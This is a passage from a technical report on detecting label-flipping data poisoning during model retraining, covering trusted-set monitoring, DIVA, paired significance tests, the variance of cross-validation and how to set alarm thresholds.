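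*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that a trusted set may sometimes be impossible to collect, and that a defender with enough trusted data could simply train on it. Monitoring is most useful when the operator has the budget to verify a few thousand examples but not a whole training set. For operators who can't verify any, methods such as DIVA try to estimate how the model would score on correct labels.

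Human reviewers catch most flipped labels but not all of them. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies. Each person inspected a set of 1,000 small photographs, a tenth of which had been poisoned using one of 16 attacks. Only one attack changed just the labels, and the three people who reviewed it caught 91.67 per cent of the poisoned photographs. Across the study, reviewers also wrongly flagged 9.13 per cent of the clean photographs.

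If an operator discarded every example such a reviewer flagged, about 1 per cent of the remaining labels would still be wrong. The operator would also lose difficult but correctly labelled examples, which would make the trusted set easier than the real data. It is better to have a second reviewer settle the disputed labels.

Zeng and colleagues found that some defences fail if their verified data contain even a few bad examples. One detector's catch rate fell from 99.95 per cent of poisoned images to 3.11 per cent when its verified set of 100 included a single poisoned image. Score monitoring should be much more tolerant. If 1 per cent of the trusted labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time scores only 0.9 points lower. The drop is about the same every round, so it hardly affects the comparison between rounds. The serious danger is that an attacker mislabels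 the same kind of example in both the batch and the trusted set, because a model that learned the flips would then score better on those examples.

### Ageing and repeated use

A trusted set becomes less representative as the incoming data change. In one of Ghiani and colleagues' collections, which covers 2014 to 2018, a detector trained on all the data so far caught 92 per cent of malware from current and earlier periods, but only 71 per cent from current and later ones. A trusted set of old apps would therefore have overstated how well the detector worked on new ones. It might also lack examples of a new malware family whose labels an attacker was flipping.

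The operator can add a group of newly verified examples every month and keep a separate score for each group. The operator should score the model already in service on each new group before using that group to judge a new model, because a lower score could otherwise just mean that the new examples are harder. If the model in service, which is unchanged, does worse on this month's group than on last month's, the data have probably changed. Renggli and colleagues suggest testing one fixed model on a series of test sets in this way, although their own system does not detect drift. If the correct labels may have changed, someone also needs to recheck or retire the older groups.

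Repeated use of the same test examples can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which a developer makes 50 comparisons on the same 200 test examples and picks the winner. The winner scores 92.0 per cent on those examples but 86.0 per cent on 200 the developer has never used. Its true accuracy is about 86 per cent, so about six points of the first score are due to luck.

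An operator who tests one model per round and does not adjust it in response runs little risk of this. The risk grows if the operator responds to a failed test by changing the settings or dropping part of the batch, then tries again until a version passes. A poisoned model may then pass by luck and go undetected.

Renggli and colleagues calculated how many labels are needed in the worst case. Estimating one model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with a 1 in 10,000 risk of missing that margin, takes about 46,000 labels. Testing 32 models on the same set to the same standard takes about 63,000, provided the developers do not see the results.

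If they learn after each test whether the model passed, they can adapt the next model to the result. Thirty-two tests can produce 2³² different sequences of passes and failures, and a guarantee that covers all of them takes about 157,000 labels. That is far fewer than 32 separate test sets would need, because the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of sequences. With a tolerance of five points instead of one, 6,279 labels are enough. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that repeatedly revise themselves, since each decision to adopt a revision reveals something about the test set.

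In practice, reuse often does less harm than these calculations allow for. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting to the test data. Models score 3 to 15 per cent lower on a new version of one well-known image test set and 11 to 14 per cent lower on a new version of another, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images, not to reuse. For an operator who checks one model a week, ageing is probably a more pressing reason than reuse to refresh the trusted set.

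Limiting reuse is still easy. Renggli and colleagues' system counts the tests and requires a new set after an agreed number, such as 32. Developers can then use the old set for their own experiments. Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers could label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day, assuming two seconds per label. Verifying a malware sample or a medical scan would take much longer, so operators in those fields will probably have to accept a smaller set and a wider margin of error.

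## Detection when no labels can be trusted

Many operators have no trusted set. Verifying labels may cost too much, or nobody may know the correct ones for months. These operators validate each new model on held-out examples from the same source as the batch, so an attacker who flips labels in the batch flips some of the validation labels too.

No calculation on the data alone can expose every label-flipping attack. Suppose every parcel-delivery notice in the training data is labelled "not spam". The operator would have the same data whether the notices are legitimate or an attacker has mislabelled them all. Detection therefore needs outside information, such as an early batch that the operator assumes is clean, or other datasets with correct labels.

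### Validation data from a poisoned source

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues studied this problem in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. Their networks learn to recognise images in stages, called tasks. Each task contains images from new classes, and the network keeps no images from earlier tasks. The attacker can alter only one task, either by blurring every image in it or by blurring the images in only half of its classes. Blurring half of the classes pushes the network to tell classes apart by the blur.

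On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a network trained on an unaltered task correctly classified 78.9 per cent of clean test images from that task. This fell to 64.4 per cent when the attacker blurred all the classes and 52.2 per cent when the attacker blurred half of them. A defender without clean test images can only hold out part of the task's own data, which the attacker has also blurred, and on those images the network's accuracy looked reasonable. Without an attack, accuracy on the held-out images was almost the same as on the test images.

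Even a low validation score would have been hard to interpret, because some classes are harder than others and the defender can't know in advance how accurate the network should be on new ones. The operator of a spam filter, by contrast, can use earlier batches to estimate what score to expect, because every batch contains the same two classes.

The attacker in Pawlak and colleagues' study changed the images but left the labels correct, so the result applies to label flipping only if the model can learn the flips. Random flips, which the model can't learn, still lower the validation score.

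Held-out examples from earlier rounds can help, because an attacker who controls only the latest batch cannot change them. Pawlak and colleagues measured accuracy on earlier classes just after the poisoned task, using the Tiny ImageNet dataset. Accuracy was 39.8 per cent without an attack, 32.5 per cent when the attacker blurred half the new classes and 21.2 per cent when the attacker blurred all of them. But when the attacker used five corruptions instead of one, accuracy on the earlier classes fell by less than a point, even though accuracy on the new classes fell by 10 to 12 points.

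In other tests, the networks trained on 2,000 stored images along with each new task, and the attacks did almost no harm to accuracy on earlier classes. For an operator who uses a replay buffer or retrains on the whole pool, a steady score on old examples therefore does not prove that the new batch is clean.

### Measuring how much training changes the model

Pawlak and colleagues' own detector measures how much each task changes the network, without using accuracy. It uses activations, the numbers that each layer produces in response to an image. The defender averages them over the task's images before and after training on the task, then calculates how far each layer's average has moved. Plotting the running total of these distances layer by layer gives a rising line, which is steeper when the network has changed more.

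To set a threshold, the defender trains several times on an early task, assumed to be clean, using different random seeds, and records the angle of the line each time. The threshold can be the largest of these angles or a slightly lower value. Any later task whose line is steeper than the threshold raises an alarm. The table shows how four thresholds performed.

| Threshold | False alarm rate (%) | Detection rate, all classes blurred (%) | Detection rate, half of classes blurred (%) |
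| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest angle | 2.2 | 80 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 2.2 | 85 | 70 |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 8.9 | 95 | 70 |
| 75th percentile | 20.0 | 95 | 80 |

With the largest angle as the threshold, the detector was right about 92.3 per cent of tasks in the test of the first attack and 86.2 per cent in the test of the second. The published rates fit a test of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, in which a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right only 69 per cent of the time. This conflicts with Pawlak and colleagues' statement that 92 per cent of their test tasks were clean, which would raise that baseline to 92 per cent and make the detector's totals unimpressive.

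The rates in the table are more informative than the totals because they don't depend on the mix of clean and poisoned tasks, but they are still rough. If there were 45 clean tasks, a false alarm rate of 2.2 per cent would mean one false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as about 12 per cent.

Another weakness is that the threshold comes from one task repeated with different seeds, so it reflects random variation in training but not differences between honest batches. An honest batch full of a new kind of spam might change a spam filter as much as a poisoned batch would. The detector might well work on flipped labels, since a network has to change to learn them, but Pawlak and colleagues did not test this.

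Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, compare each round with several recent ones instead. They track the model's parameters, which move a long way after a poisoned batch but may also do so when a clean batch corrects the damage from an earlier poisoned one. Hu and Duan therefore combine the last two updates into a score that removes the influence of all earlier rounds. They raise an alarm if the score is at least 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores.

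One experiment split CIFAR-100 at random into 100 batches of 500 images, ten of which were poisoned. The model was a pretrained network, and only its final layer was trained further. The detector found all ten attacks, although accuracy on clean test images stayed too steady to give a clear sign of them. It also found every attack on a small network trained from scratch on a similar dataset.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the attacker added the same large number to every feature of every example in a poisoned batch and did not change the labels. The clean batches were random samples of one collection, so they differed from each other far less than batches of real spam collected over a year would.

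Hu and Duan's mathematical results cover altered labels, though in models that predict numbers instead of classes. They prove that, with their detector, the model's error shrinks towards zero over many rounds if the total number of poisoned rounds stays fixed and the batches are informative enough. If the attacker can poison a constant share of all rounds and shift the labels in a consistent direction, then in some cases no method that works by limiting the size of updates can guarantee this.

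The proof uses a simple case in which the model has to learn a single number and the attacker adds 5 to the labels in every batch. A model that keeps learning from the batches will settle on an answer 5 too high, while one that gives them too little weight will never correct its initial error. There is also no sudden change to detect, because every round is poisoned in the same way, and comparing rounds can only work if some of them are clean.

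### Predicting accuracy on correct labels

An operator with a single suspect dataset has no earlier rounds to compare it with. *Poison is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) presents DIVA, a method designed for this situation. DIVA estimates how accurate a classifier would be on correct labels, then checks whether the classifier's accuracy on the dataset's own labels is suspiciously high.

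The idea came from a difference between random and optimised flips. When Chang and colleagues flipped labels at random, a classifier's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on a clean test set fell at similar rates. Optimised flips left training accuracy almost flat while test accuracy fell. (A cross-validation score might have fallen more under the same attack.)

DIVA works as follows:

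1. Collect datasets with correct labels, set aside a test set from each, and make many copies of the rest with different shares of random or optimised flips.
2. Train a classifier on each copy and record its accuracy on the clean test set.
3. Describe each copy by more than 20 complexity measures, which are numbers that express how hard the classes are to separate. For example, one might measure how often an example's nearest neighbour has a different label.
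4. Fit a regression model that predicts clean accuracy from these measures.
5. Calculate the same measures for the suspect dataset and use the regression to predict clean accuracy.
6. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset and score it against the labels it carries, usually by cross-validation. Raise an alarm if this score exceeds the prediction by more than a threshold.

The operator needs to do the first four steps only once. Chang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold as a percentage of the measured score. If the classifier scores 90 per cent and the operator tolerates a 5 per cent difference, the threshold is 4.5 points, so a predicted clean accuracy below 85.5 per cent raises an alarm.

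DIVA therefore complements the cross-validation check. Random flips should leave only a small gap between measured and predicted accuracy, but the gap should widen if the classifier learns the flips. Before DIVA, *Causative label flip attack detection with data complexity measures* (Chan, He and colleagues, 2020) proposed using complexity measures against label flipping.

Chang and colleagues tested DIVA on ten public two-class datasets, fitting the regression on nine and testing it on the tenth. They report the area under the curve, the probability that a poisoned dataset shows a larger gap than a clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. DIVA reached 0.76 against FALFA, the optimised attack used to fit the regression, and 0.78 against ALFA, an optimised attack not used to fit it. Against PoisSVM, which adds poisoned examples instead of flipping existing labels,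 DIVA reached only 0.60, although PoisSVM did little harm on half of the datasets.

These results are well above chance but too weak to justify rejecting a batch automatically. A likely reason is that the error in predicting clean accuracy was often as large as the drop caused by poisoning. The predictions were typically off by 10 to 12 points, while flipping 10 per cent of the labels with FALFA lowered accuracy by only 2 to 12 points, depending on the dataset.

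Honest labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Chang and colleagues generated 50 artificial datasets and set the threshold so that DIVA raised false alarms on 2 per cent of them. They then added random label errors, to represent careless labelling, without changing the threshold.

| Honest label errors (%) | False alarm rate (%) | Detection rate with a 20% attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 52 |
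| 5 | 6 | 58 |
| 10 | 12 | 56 |
| 20 | 28 | 60 |
| 30 | 46 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 64 |

When 30 per cent of the labels are honest errors, an alarm from DIVA is weak evidence of poisoning, because DIVA flags nearly half of unpoisoned datasets and only 60 per cent of poisoned ones. Its accuracy also depends on how difficult the data is. In a separate test with one threshold for all datasets, DIVA gave false alarms on 28 per cent of the hard ones. It gave none on the easy ones but missed every attack that poisoned 10 per cent of the data or less, so a lower threshold would have suited them better. When Chang and colleagues varied the threshold for each level of difficulty, the area under the curve was 0.94 for easy datasets and 0.78 for hard ones.

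A simpler method sometimes did better than DIVA. It relabels examples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours and raises an alarm if it relabels too many. With 20 per cent honest errors and a 20 per cent attack, this method detected 70 per cent of poisoned datasets with a false alarm rate of 12 per cent, while DIVA detected 60 per cent with a false alarm rate of 28 per cent. DIVA was much better against heavy attacks. With the same honest errors and a 40 per cent attack, DIVA detected 74 per cent of poisoned datasets, while the simpler method detected only 28 per cent, probably because so many of the neighbours also had wrong labels.

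An operator who retrains regularly could avoid part of DIVA's problem by comparing the gap it measures for the new batch with the gaps for earlier batches. If annotators make mistakes at a steady rate, the usual gap should be fairly steady too, even if it is large. Chang and colleagues tested only single datasets, so this is only a suggestion.

### Using features learned without labels

The neighbour method depends on how the operator measures similarity. Operators often compare examples using features from their own trained network. If that network has learned flipped labels, it may place a dog mislabelled as a cat among the real cats, where its wrong label matches its neighbours' labels.

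Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much the choice of features matters. They used an attack that flips 3 per cent of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 to make the network misclassify images containing a particular pattern. In one test, the aim was to make the network mistake dogs for cats. For each training image, they calculated the share of its nearest neighbours with a different label, then repeated the calculation on the same labels with other sets of features.

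Dey and Islam tried to pick out flipped images using features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. The area under the curve was 0.546, hardly better than guessing. Features from the same type of network trained on correct labels gave 0.995, so the poor result came from the flipped labels rather than the network's design. Features from DINOv2, a public network trained on unlabeled images, gave 0.967.

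An operator could apply this method to retraining by calculating the average disagreement between neighbours in each batch and watching for a sudden rise. If the operator never updates the public network, a rise must come from the new data, not from a change in the model. But Dey and Islam worked with a fixed dataset, so they did not measure how much disagreement varies between honest batches. The method also requires a public network that suits the data, which may be hard to find for malware or network traffic.

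The method also requires most similar examples to have correct labels. In the dog and cat test, the attack flipped the labels of about 28 per cent of the dogs, so a mislabelled dog still had many correctly labelled dogs nearby. If delivery scams all had the same wrong label, the comparison would not flag them unless it included enough similar old scams with correct labels.

Even a few verified labels can help where these methods fail. Nobody knows how few are enough in general. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a test for poisoned datasets that uses some clean data, but leaves open how much such a test needs. For a direct check of the labels, though, detection rates are easy to calculate. Suppose annotators normally get 1 per cent of labels wrong, and a careful reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen labels from each batch. If the operator holds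 any batch with at least four wrong labels in the sample, about 2 per cent of unpoisoned batches will raise a false alarm. The check will detect about 74 per cent of batches in which 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, and practically all of those in which 20 per cent are wrong. It works whether or not the model could learn the flips, because the reviewer judges each example directly.

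## Setting the alarm threshold for a single round

An operator can set the threshold for a score so that the false alarm rate is known in advance, as it is for a reviewer who holds a batch after finding four wrong labels in 100. The operator decides what share of unpoisoned rounds can tolerably raise a false alarm, works out how far the score moves by chance in those rounds, and sets the threshold so that only that share of the movements exceeds it. The detection rate then depends on how much further an attack moves the score.

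### Scores from separate examples

Suppose a spam filter correctly classifies 95 per cent of all incoming email, and the operator scores it on 2,000 trusted emails. A different 2,000 would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance differences. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* examples, it is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), which is 0.49 percentage points here.

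If the operator scores last round's filter on one set of 2,000 emails and this round's filter on another, both scores vary by chance. Each score has a standard error of 0.487 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 0.487, or 0.69 points. Chance differences roughly follow a bell curve, on which 5 per cent of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors below the average. If the two filters are equally accurate, setting the alarm threshold at a drop of 1.645 × 0.69, or about 1.13 points, gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

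This check is weak. If poisoning has lowered the filter's accuracy by one point, the measured fall exceeds 1.13 points only about 42 per cent of the time. Detecting a one-point drop 80 per cent of the time would take about 6,000 emails in each set.

A longer baseline helps a little. If the operator compares the new score with the average of ten earlier ones, each from its own 2,000 emails, the threshold falls to 0.84 points and the detection rate rises to about 61 per cent. Averaging is useful for cross-validation scores on new batches because every batch contains different examples.

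### Scoring both models on the same examples

With a trusted set, the operator can do much better by scoring both filters on the same 2,000 emails. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | New filter right | New filter wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old filter right | 1,870 | 30 |
| Old filter wrong | 10 | 90 |

The old filter scores 95 per cent and the new one 94. Both filters got 1,960 of the emails right or both got them wrong, so the difference comes entirely from the other 40, which are 2 per cent of the set. If the filters were equally accurate, each of those 40 would be as likely to be a correction as a new mistake.

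The standard error of the difference is then √(0.02/2,000), or 0.32 points, less than half its value with separate sets. The threshold for a 5 per cent false alarm rate falls to 0.52 points, and the check detects a true one-point drop about 94 per cent of the time.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, is based on this idea. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of new mistakes and *c* is the number of corrections. In the example this is 20²/40, or 10, which is the square of the fall measured in standard errors.

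*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version that needs no bell curve. This version calculates how often 40 fair coin tosses would give at least 30 heads, which is about once in 900. For a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, the operator would raise an alarm at 26 or more new mistakes out of 40. Because the counts are whole numbers, the actual rate is 4 per cent.

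The test is one-sided, so only a fall can raise an alarm, which suits a trusted score. A batch's cross-validation score, however, can rise if the model learns the flips. An operator who also wants an alarm for rises can keep the total false alarm rate at 5 per cent by replacing 1.645 with 1.96.

How much the operator gains from testing both models on the same examples depends on how often only one of them is correct. The table shows results for 2,000 trusted examples and a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

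| Examples that only one model gets right | Threshold (points) | Detection rate for a one-point drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.52 | 94% |
| 4% | 0.74 | 72% |
| 8% | 1.04 | 47% |
| 9.5% | 1.13 | 42% |

If two models with 95 per cent accuracy made unrelated mistakes, they would differ on 9.5 per cent of examples, and the operator would gain nothing by testing both on the same set instead of separate sets.

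The operator has to measure this share, because accuracy alone does not reveal it. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), two models with accuracies of 90 and 91 per cent might disagree on anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent of examples. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the upper limit is the sum of the two error rates.

Kübler and colleagues tried their test on large language models that had been compressed to run faster. They first reran one uncompressed model four times on about 25,000 questions, changing only the hardware or the serving software. Rounding differences alone switched 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of its answers between right and wrong, and the test raised no alarm in any rerun. A fixed threshold of two points would have missed one compressed version's fall of 0.79 points, although chance would produce a fall that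 large less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

Another compressed version changed almost as many answers with no measurable loss of accuracy, so the number of changed answers is a poor alarm signal by itself. Four reruns are too few to confirm a false alarm rate, and retraining a model changes it more than rerunning it does.

The test can also miss harm to a single class. Suppose a model that sorts traffic recordings makes 24 new mistakes and 16 corrections. Chance would give a result at least that bad 13 per cent of the time, so there is no alarm. But if ten of the new mistakes are on trucks and none of the corrections are, chance would give a result that bad for trucks only 1 time in 1,024. Multiplying by six, to allow for testing six classes, still gives a probability below 1 per cent. Kübler and colleagues propose a similar test, which takes the largest fall in performance on any one task,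 measured in standard errors, and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce a fall that large. In their synthetic experiments, this test worked best when only one task had got worse, while pooling all the examples worked best when the damage was widespread.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Examples on which the two filters agree don't affect the comparison, so nobody needs to check their labels. Renggli and colleagues use this to reduce the number of labels needed for testing. If a new model changes at most 10 per cent of the old one's predictions, they calculate that 2,188 labels are enough to estimate the difference in accuracy to within one point, with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a larger error. Labelling these examples would take about three hours at five seconds each.

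For a spam filter, the operator could run both versions on 100,000 fresh emails. If they disagree on 2,000, verifying those 2,000 labels gives the difference in accuracy with a standard error of 0.045 percentage points, a seventh of the error from 2,000 trusted emails chosen at random. But the next model will disagree with its predecessor on different emails, so reviewers must label a new set each round. The method also cannot reveal mistakes that both filters make.

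Kübler and colleagues go further and recommend permanently removing examples whose results rarely change. In a collection of 12,032 questions, they found 5,604 that a model always got right or always got wrong in ten slightly randomised runs. The remaining questions included most of those where compression changed the result. Removing such examples is reasonable for testing compression but risky for detecting poisoning, because an attacker may target the kind of email that the filter has always classified correctly.

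It would be safer to keep those examples and watch them closely for changes. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) finds that training one extra model on resampled data is enough to rank predictions by how likely they are to change at retraining. New mistakes on examples ranked among the least likely to change are harder to attribute to chance.

### Honest rounds differ too

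McNemar's test can show that the new model is worse than the old one, but not that a bad batch made it worse. Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) lists four sources of random variation in such comparisons: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the learning method, and wrong labels in the test data. McNemar's test does not measure the second or third, so Dietterich advises using it only where they are small. Of the five tests he compared, it was still the only one with an acceptable false alarm rate when each method could be trained only once.

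The randomness in training a neural network comes largely from its random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained one network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 500 seeds, and scores around 90.5 per cent were as common as scores around 91. That difference is about as large as the 0.52-point threshold.

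Much of this variation may be luck with particular test images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), seeds that did well on one test set did no better than average on a second. McNemar's test already allows for that kind of luck.

Differences between batches are more of a problem. A filter may learn more from one week's emails than from another's, even if every label is correct. Suppose the true accuracy of honestly trained filters varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The 0.52-point threshold would then raise an alarm in about 16 per cent of unpoisoned rounds, not 5 per cent. The filters in those rounds would really be less accurate, but not because of an attack.

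### Why the spread between folds is misleading

In ten-fold cross-validation, the ten scores are not independent, so the operator can't reliably estimate the standard error of their mean by dividing their standard deviation by √10. Any two of the models share eight-ninths of their training examples, and each example is used to test one model and train the other nine.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, analysed the consequences. For *n* examples in folds of size *m*, the variance of the cross-validation score is

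σ²/*n* + ω(*m* − 1)/*n* + γ(*n* − *m*)/*n*

Here σ² is the variance of the error on a single example, ω is the covariance between the errors on two examples in the same fold, and γ is the covariance for two examples in different folds. Covariance measures how far two errors tend to rise and fall together. The usual calculation for independent errors keeps only the first term.

Tiny covariances can matter because there are so many pairs of examples. In a batch of 10,000, if ω and γ are each one ten-thousandth of σ², they double the variance of the score.

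Differences between folds don't show this shared variation. If something unusual about the batch makes all ten models slightly worse, all ten scores fall together and the spread between them stays the same. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula applied to the errors from a single cross-validation run gives the right variance on average for every kind of data. Dividing the same data into new folds doesn't solve the problem, because the new scores are not independent of the old ones.

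How much this matters depends on the data and the learner. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations of linear regression, γ contributed little in large samples of well-behaved data. When the data contained outliers, it contributed about as much as σ², even with as many as 20 examples per parameter.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give a harsher case, with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of them relevant. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65. A batch of thousands of emails would probably be less affected, although the problem is not confined to tiny samples or linear models. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) also finds intervals that are too narrow in simulations of a related technique with random forests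 and neural networks, when the calculation ignores the correlation between folds.

Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error* gives a simple correction for scores from repeated random splits into training and test data. The usual formula multiplies the variance of the split scores by 1/*J*, where *J* is the number of splits. The corrected formula multiplies it by 1/*J* plus the ratio of test to training examples. For ten splits with nine-tenths of the data in training, this raises the factor from 0.10 to 0.21 and the standard error by 45 per cent. In tests on letter recognition, the uncorrected method raised far too many false alarms, while the corrected one was usually close to the intended rate or slightly below it. The correction is still an approximation, since it assumes that a model's error on an example depends on the number of training examples but not on which ones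 they are.

Bates and colleagues propose a more thorough method called nested cross-validation. It sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the rest, and checks how well the result predicts the score on the fold set aside. After repeating this over many random splits of the data, it subtracts the part of the discrepancy due to the fold's small size. With ten folds, each split can require training the model 100 times, and they used 200 splits.

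All these methods assume that the examples come from one unchanging source, but next month's unpoisoned spam will differ from this month's. Even a perfect standard error therefore wouldn't measure how much scores vary between real batches, which the operator needs to know.

### Replaying past rounds

The most direct way to find out is to replay old rounds that were probably unpoisoned:

1. Restore the data, settings and code from each round.
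2. Repeat the update with several random seeds.
3. Calculate the shift exactly as the live check does. If the live check averages three training runs, average three here too.
4. Sort the shifts by size and choose a high percentile as the threshold. For a 5 per cent false alarm rate, this is the 95th percentile of the falls.

The number of rounds matters more than the number of seeds. Ten seeds for each of 20 rounds give 200 shifts, but those shifts come from only 20 honest batches. Pawlak and colleagues based their threshold on a single task, which was an extreme case.

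If the operator has 20 comparable past shifts and uses the largest as the threshold, an unpoisoned new round has a 1 in 21 chance (just under 5 per cent) of exceeding it. This is an average over possible records. If the 20 past shifts happened to be unusually small, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 14 per cent. To get an average rate of 1 per cent this way, the operator needs 99 past shifts, or nearly two years of weekly retraining.

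With a shorter record, the operator can assume the scores follow a bell curve and add a margin for uncertainty. With ten earlier batch scores, for example, the threshold is 1.92 standard deviations below their average for a 5 per cent false alarm rate, and 2.96 for 1 per cent. These figures will be too small if honest batches occasionally score very badly.

Someone may have poisoned one of the old rounds, so a person should investigate any unusually large shift among them. Discarding large shifts automatically would make the threshold too low, because honest rounds sometimes produce them.

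### Measuring detection with deliberate flips

Replaying old batches gives the false alarm rate. To estimate the detection rate, the operator can flip a known share of the labels in the same batches and repeat the update. The share of these poisoned rounds that exceed the threshold is the detection rate for that amount of flipping. Repeating this with 1, 2, 3 per cent of labels flipped, and so on, gives a detection curve.

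Suppose the operator has a long record of honest batches, which average 95 per cent in cross-validation with a standard deviation of one point between batches. The formula for random flips then gives a drop of 0.9 points for each per cent of labels flipped, if the model itself gets no worse.

| Labels flipped | Alarms with threshold at 1.64 points | Alarms with threshold at 2.33 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
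| None | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 23% | 8% |
| 2% | 56% | 30% |
| 3% | 85% | 65% |
| 4% | 97% | 90% |
| 5% | almost 100% | 99% |

Flipping 20 per cent of a batch's labels would clearly trigger the alarm at either threshold, while flipping 1 per cent would usually go undetected. If honest batches varied by three points instead of one, the attacker could flip three times as many labels at the same risk of detection. More consistent labelling therefore makes poisoning easier to detect, as well as improving the model.

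Real replays are still necessary, because flips may also harm the model and attackers don't have to choose labels at random. The operator should test flips in one direction, flips confined to one class, and groups of similar examples with the same wrong label. Each pattern needs its own curve for both the batch score and the trusted score.

A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If 16 of 20 poisoned replays raise an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 per cent. The operator can easily add trials by flipping different labels in the same batches, but they will still reflect only the batches on record. The experimental models and flipped labels must stay out of the live system.

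### When attacks are rare

Even a good check raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 round in 100 is poisoned, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent and the detection rate is 80 per cent. Out of 10,000 rounds, 100 are poisoned and 80 of these raise an alarm. The other 9,900 rounds produce 495 false alarms. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14 per cent, are real.

A higher threshold, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 60 per cent, gives 60 real alarms and 99 false ones, so about 38 per cent of alarms are real. It also misses 20 more poisoned rounds than the lower threshold.

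Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that the effect makes the false alarm rate the limiting factor for systems that look for break-ins on computer networks, and the same is true here. In the first example, raising the detection rate from 80 to 100 per cent would increase the share of alarms that are real only from 14 to 17 per cent. With a detection rate of 60 per cent, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.6 per cent for half of the alarms to be real.

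Retraining rounds are much less frequent than network connections, so false alarms are easier to tolerate. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a weekly check raises about 2.6 false alarms a year, which a team can investigate, but an hourly check would raise more than one a day. According to a lecture from the University of Texas at Austin, frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detector.

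Nobody has good figures for how often attackers poison retraining data, and the rate surely varies between systems. Gmail faced at least four large attempts within a few months. If 1 round in 10 is poisoned, 64 per cent of alarms are real at the 5 per cent false alarm rate. An operator should calculate the share of real alarms for several plausible attack rates before deciding how staff should respond to an alarm.

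*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A reasonable compromise is a second check, in which the operator holds the batch briefly, retrains with new seeds and scores the result on fresh trusted examples. If this check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, two alarms in a row mean a 72 per cent chance of poisoning. In practice the chance will be lower, since concept drift or a software fault can trigger both alarms.

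### Weighing a held batch against a poisoned release

A false alarm rate of 5 per cent is only a convention. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Holding back a clean batch does more harm to a malware detector that goes out of date quickly than to a model whose data hardly change. Releasing a poisoned model may cause anything from slightly more spam to a missed cancer. An operator who can restore the previous model within minutes will lose less from a missed detection.

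Suppose a false alarm costs $2,000, a missed detection costs $100,000, and 1 round in 100 is poisoned. A lower threshold that flags 5 per cent of clean rounds and 80 per cent of poisoned ones costs an average of $299 per round, $99 for false alarms and $200 for missed detections. A higher threshold that flags 1 per cent of clean rounds and 60 per cent of poisoned ones costs $420. If a missed detection costs only $20,000, the higher threshold is better, at about $100 per round compared with $139 for the lower one. The two are equally good when a missed detection costs about 20 times as much as a false alarm.

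The operator can also calculate the best threshold directly for an attack of a given size. If the attack lowers the score by *d* points, the shift has a standard error of *s* points, a share *p* of rounds is poisoned, and a missed detection costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, then

best threshold = *d*/2 + (*s*²/*d*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(*pR*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the point at which the expected cost of holding the batch equals the expected cost of accepting it, assuming that shifts follow a bell curve with the same spread in clean and poisoned rounds. The table applies the formula to the earlier test on 2,000 shared examples, with a one-point drop and 1 round in 100 poisoned.

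| Cost of a missed detection, relative to a false alarm | Best threshold (points) | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 6% | 94% |
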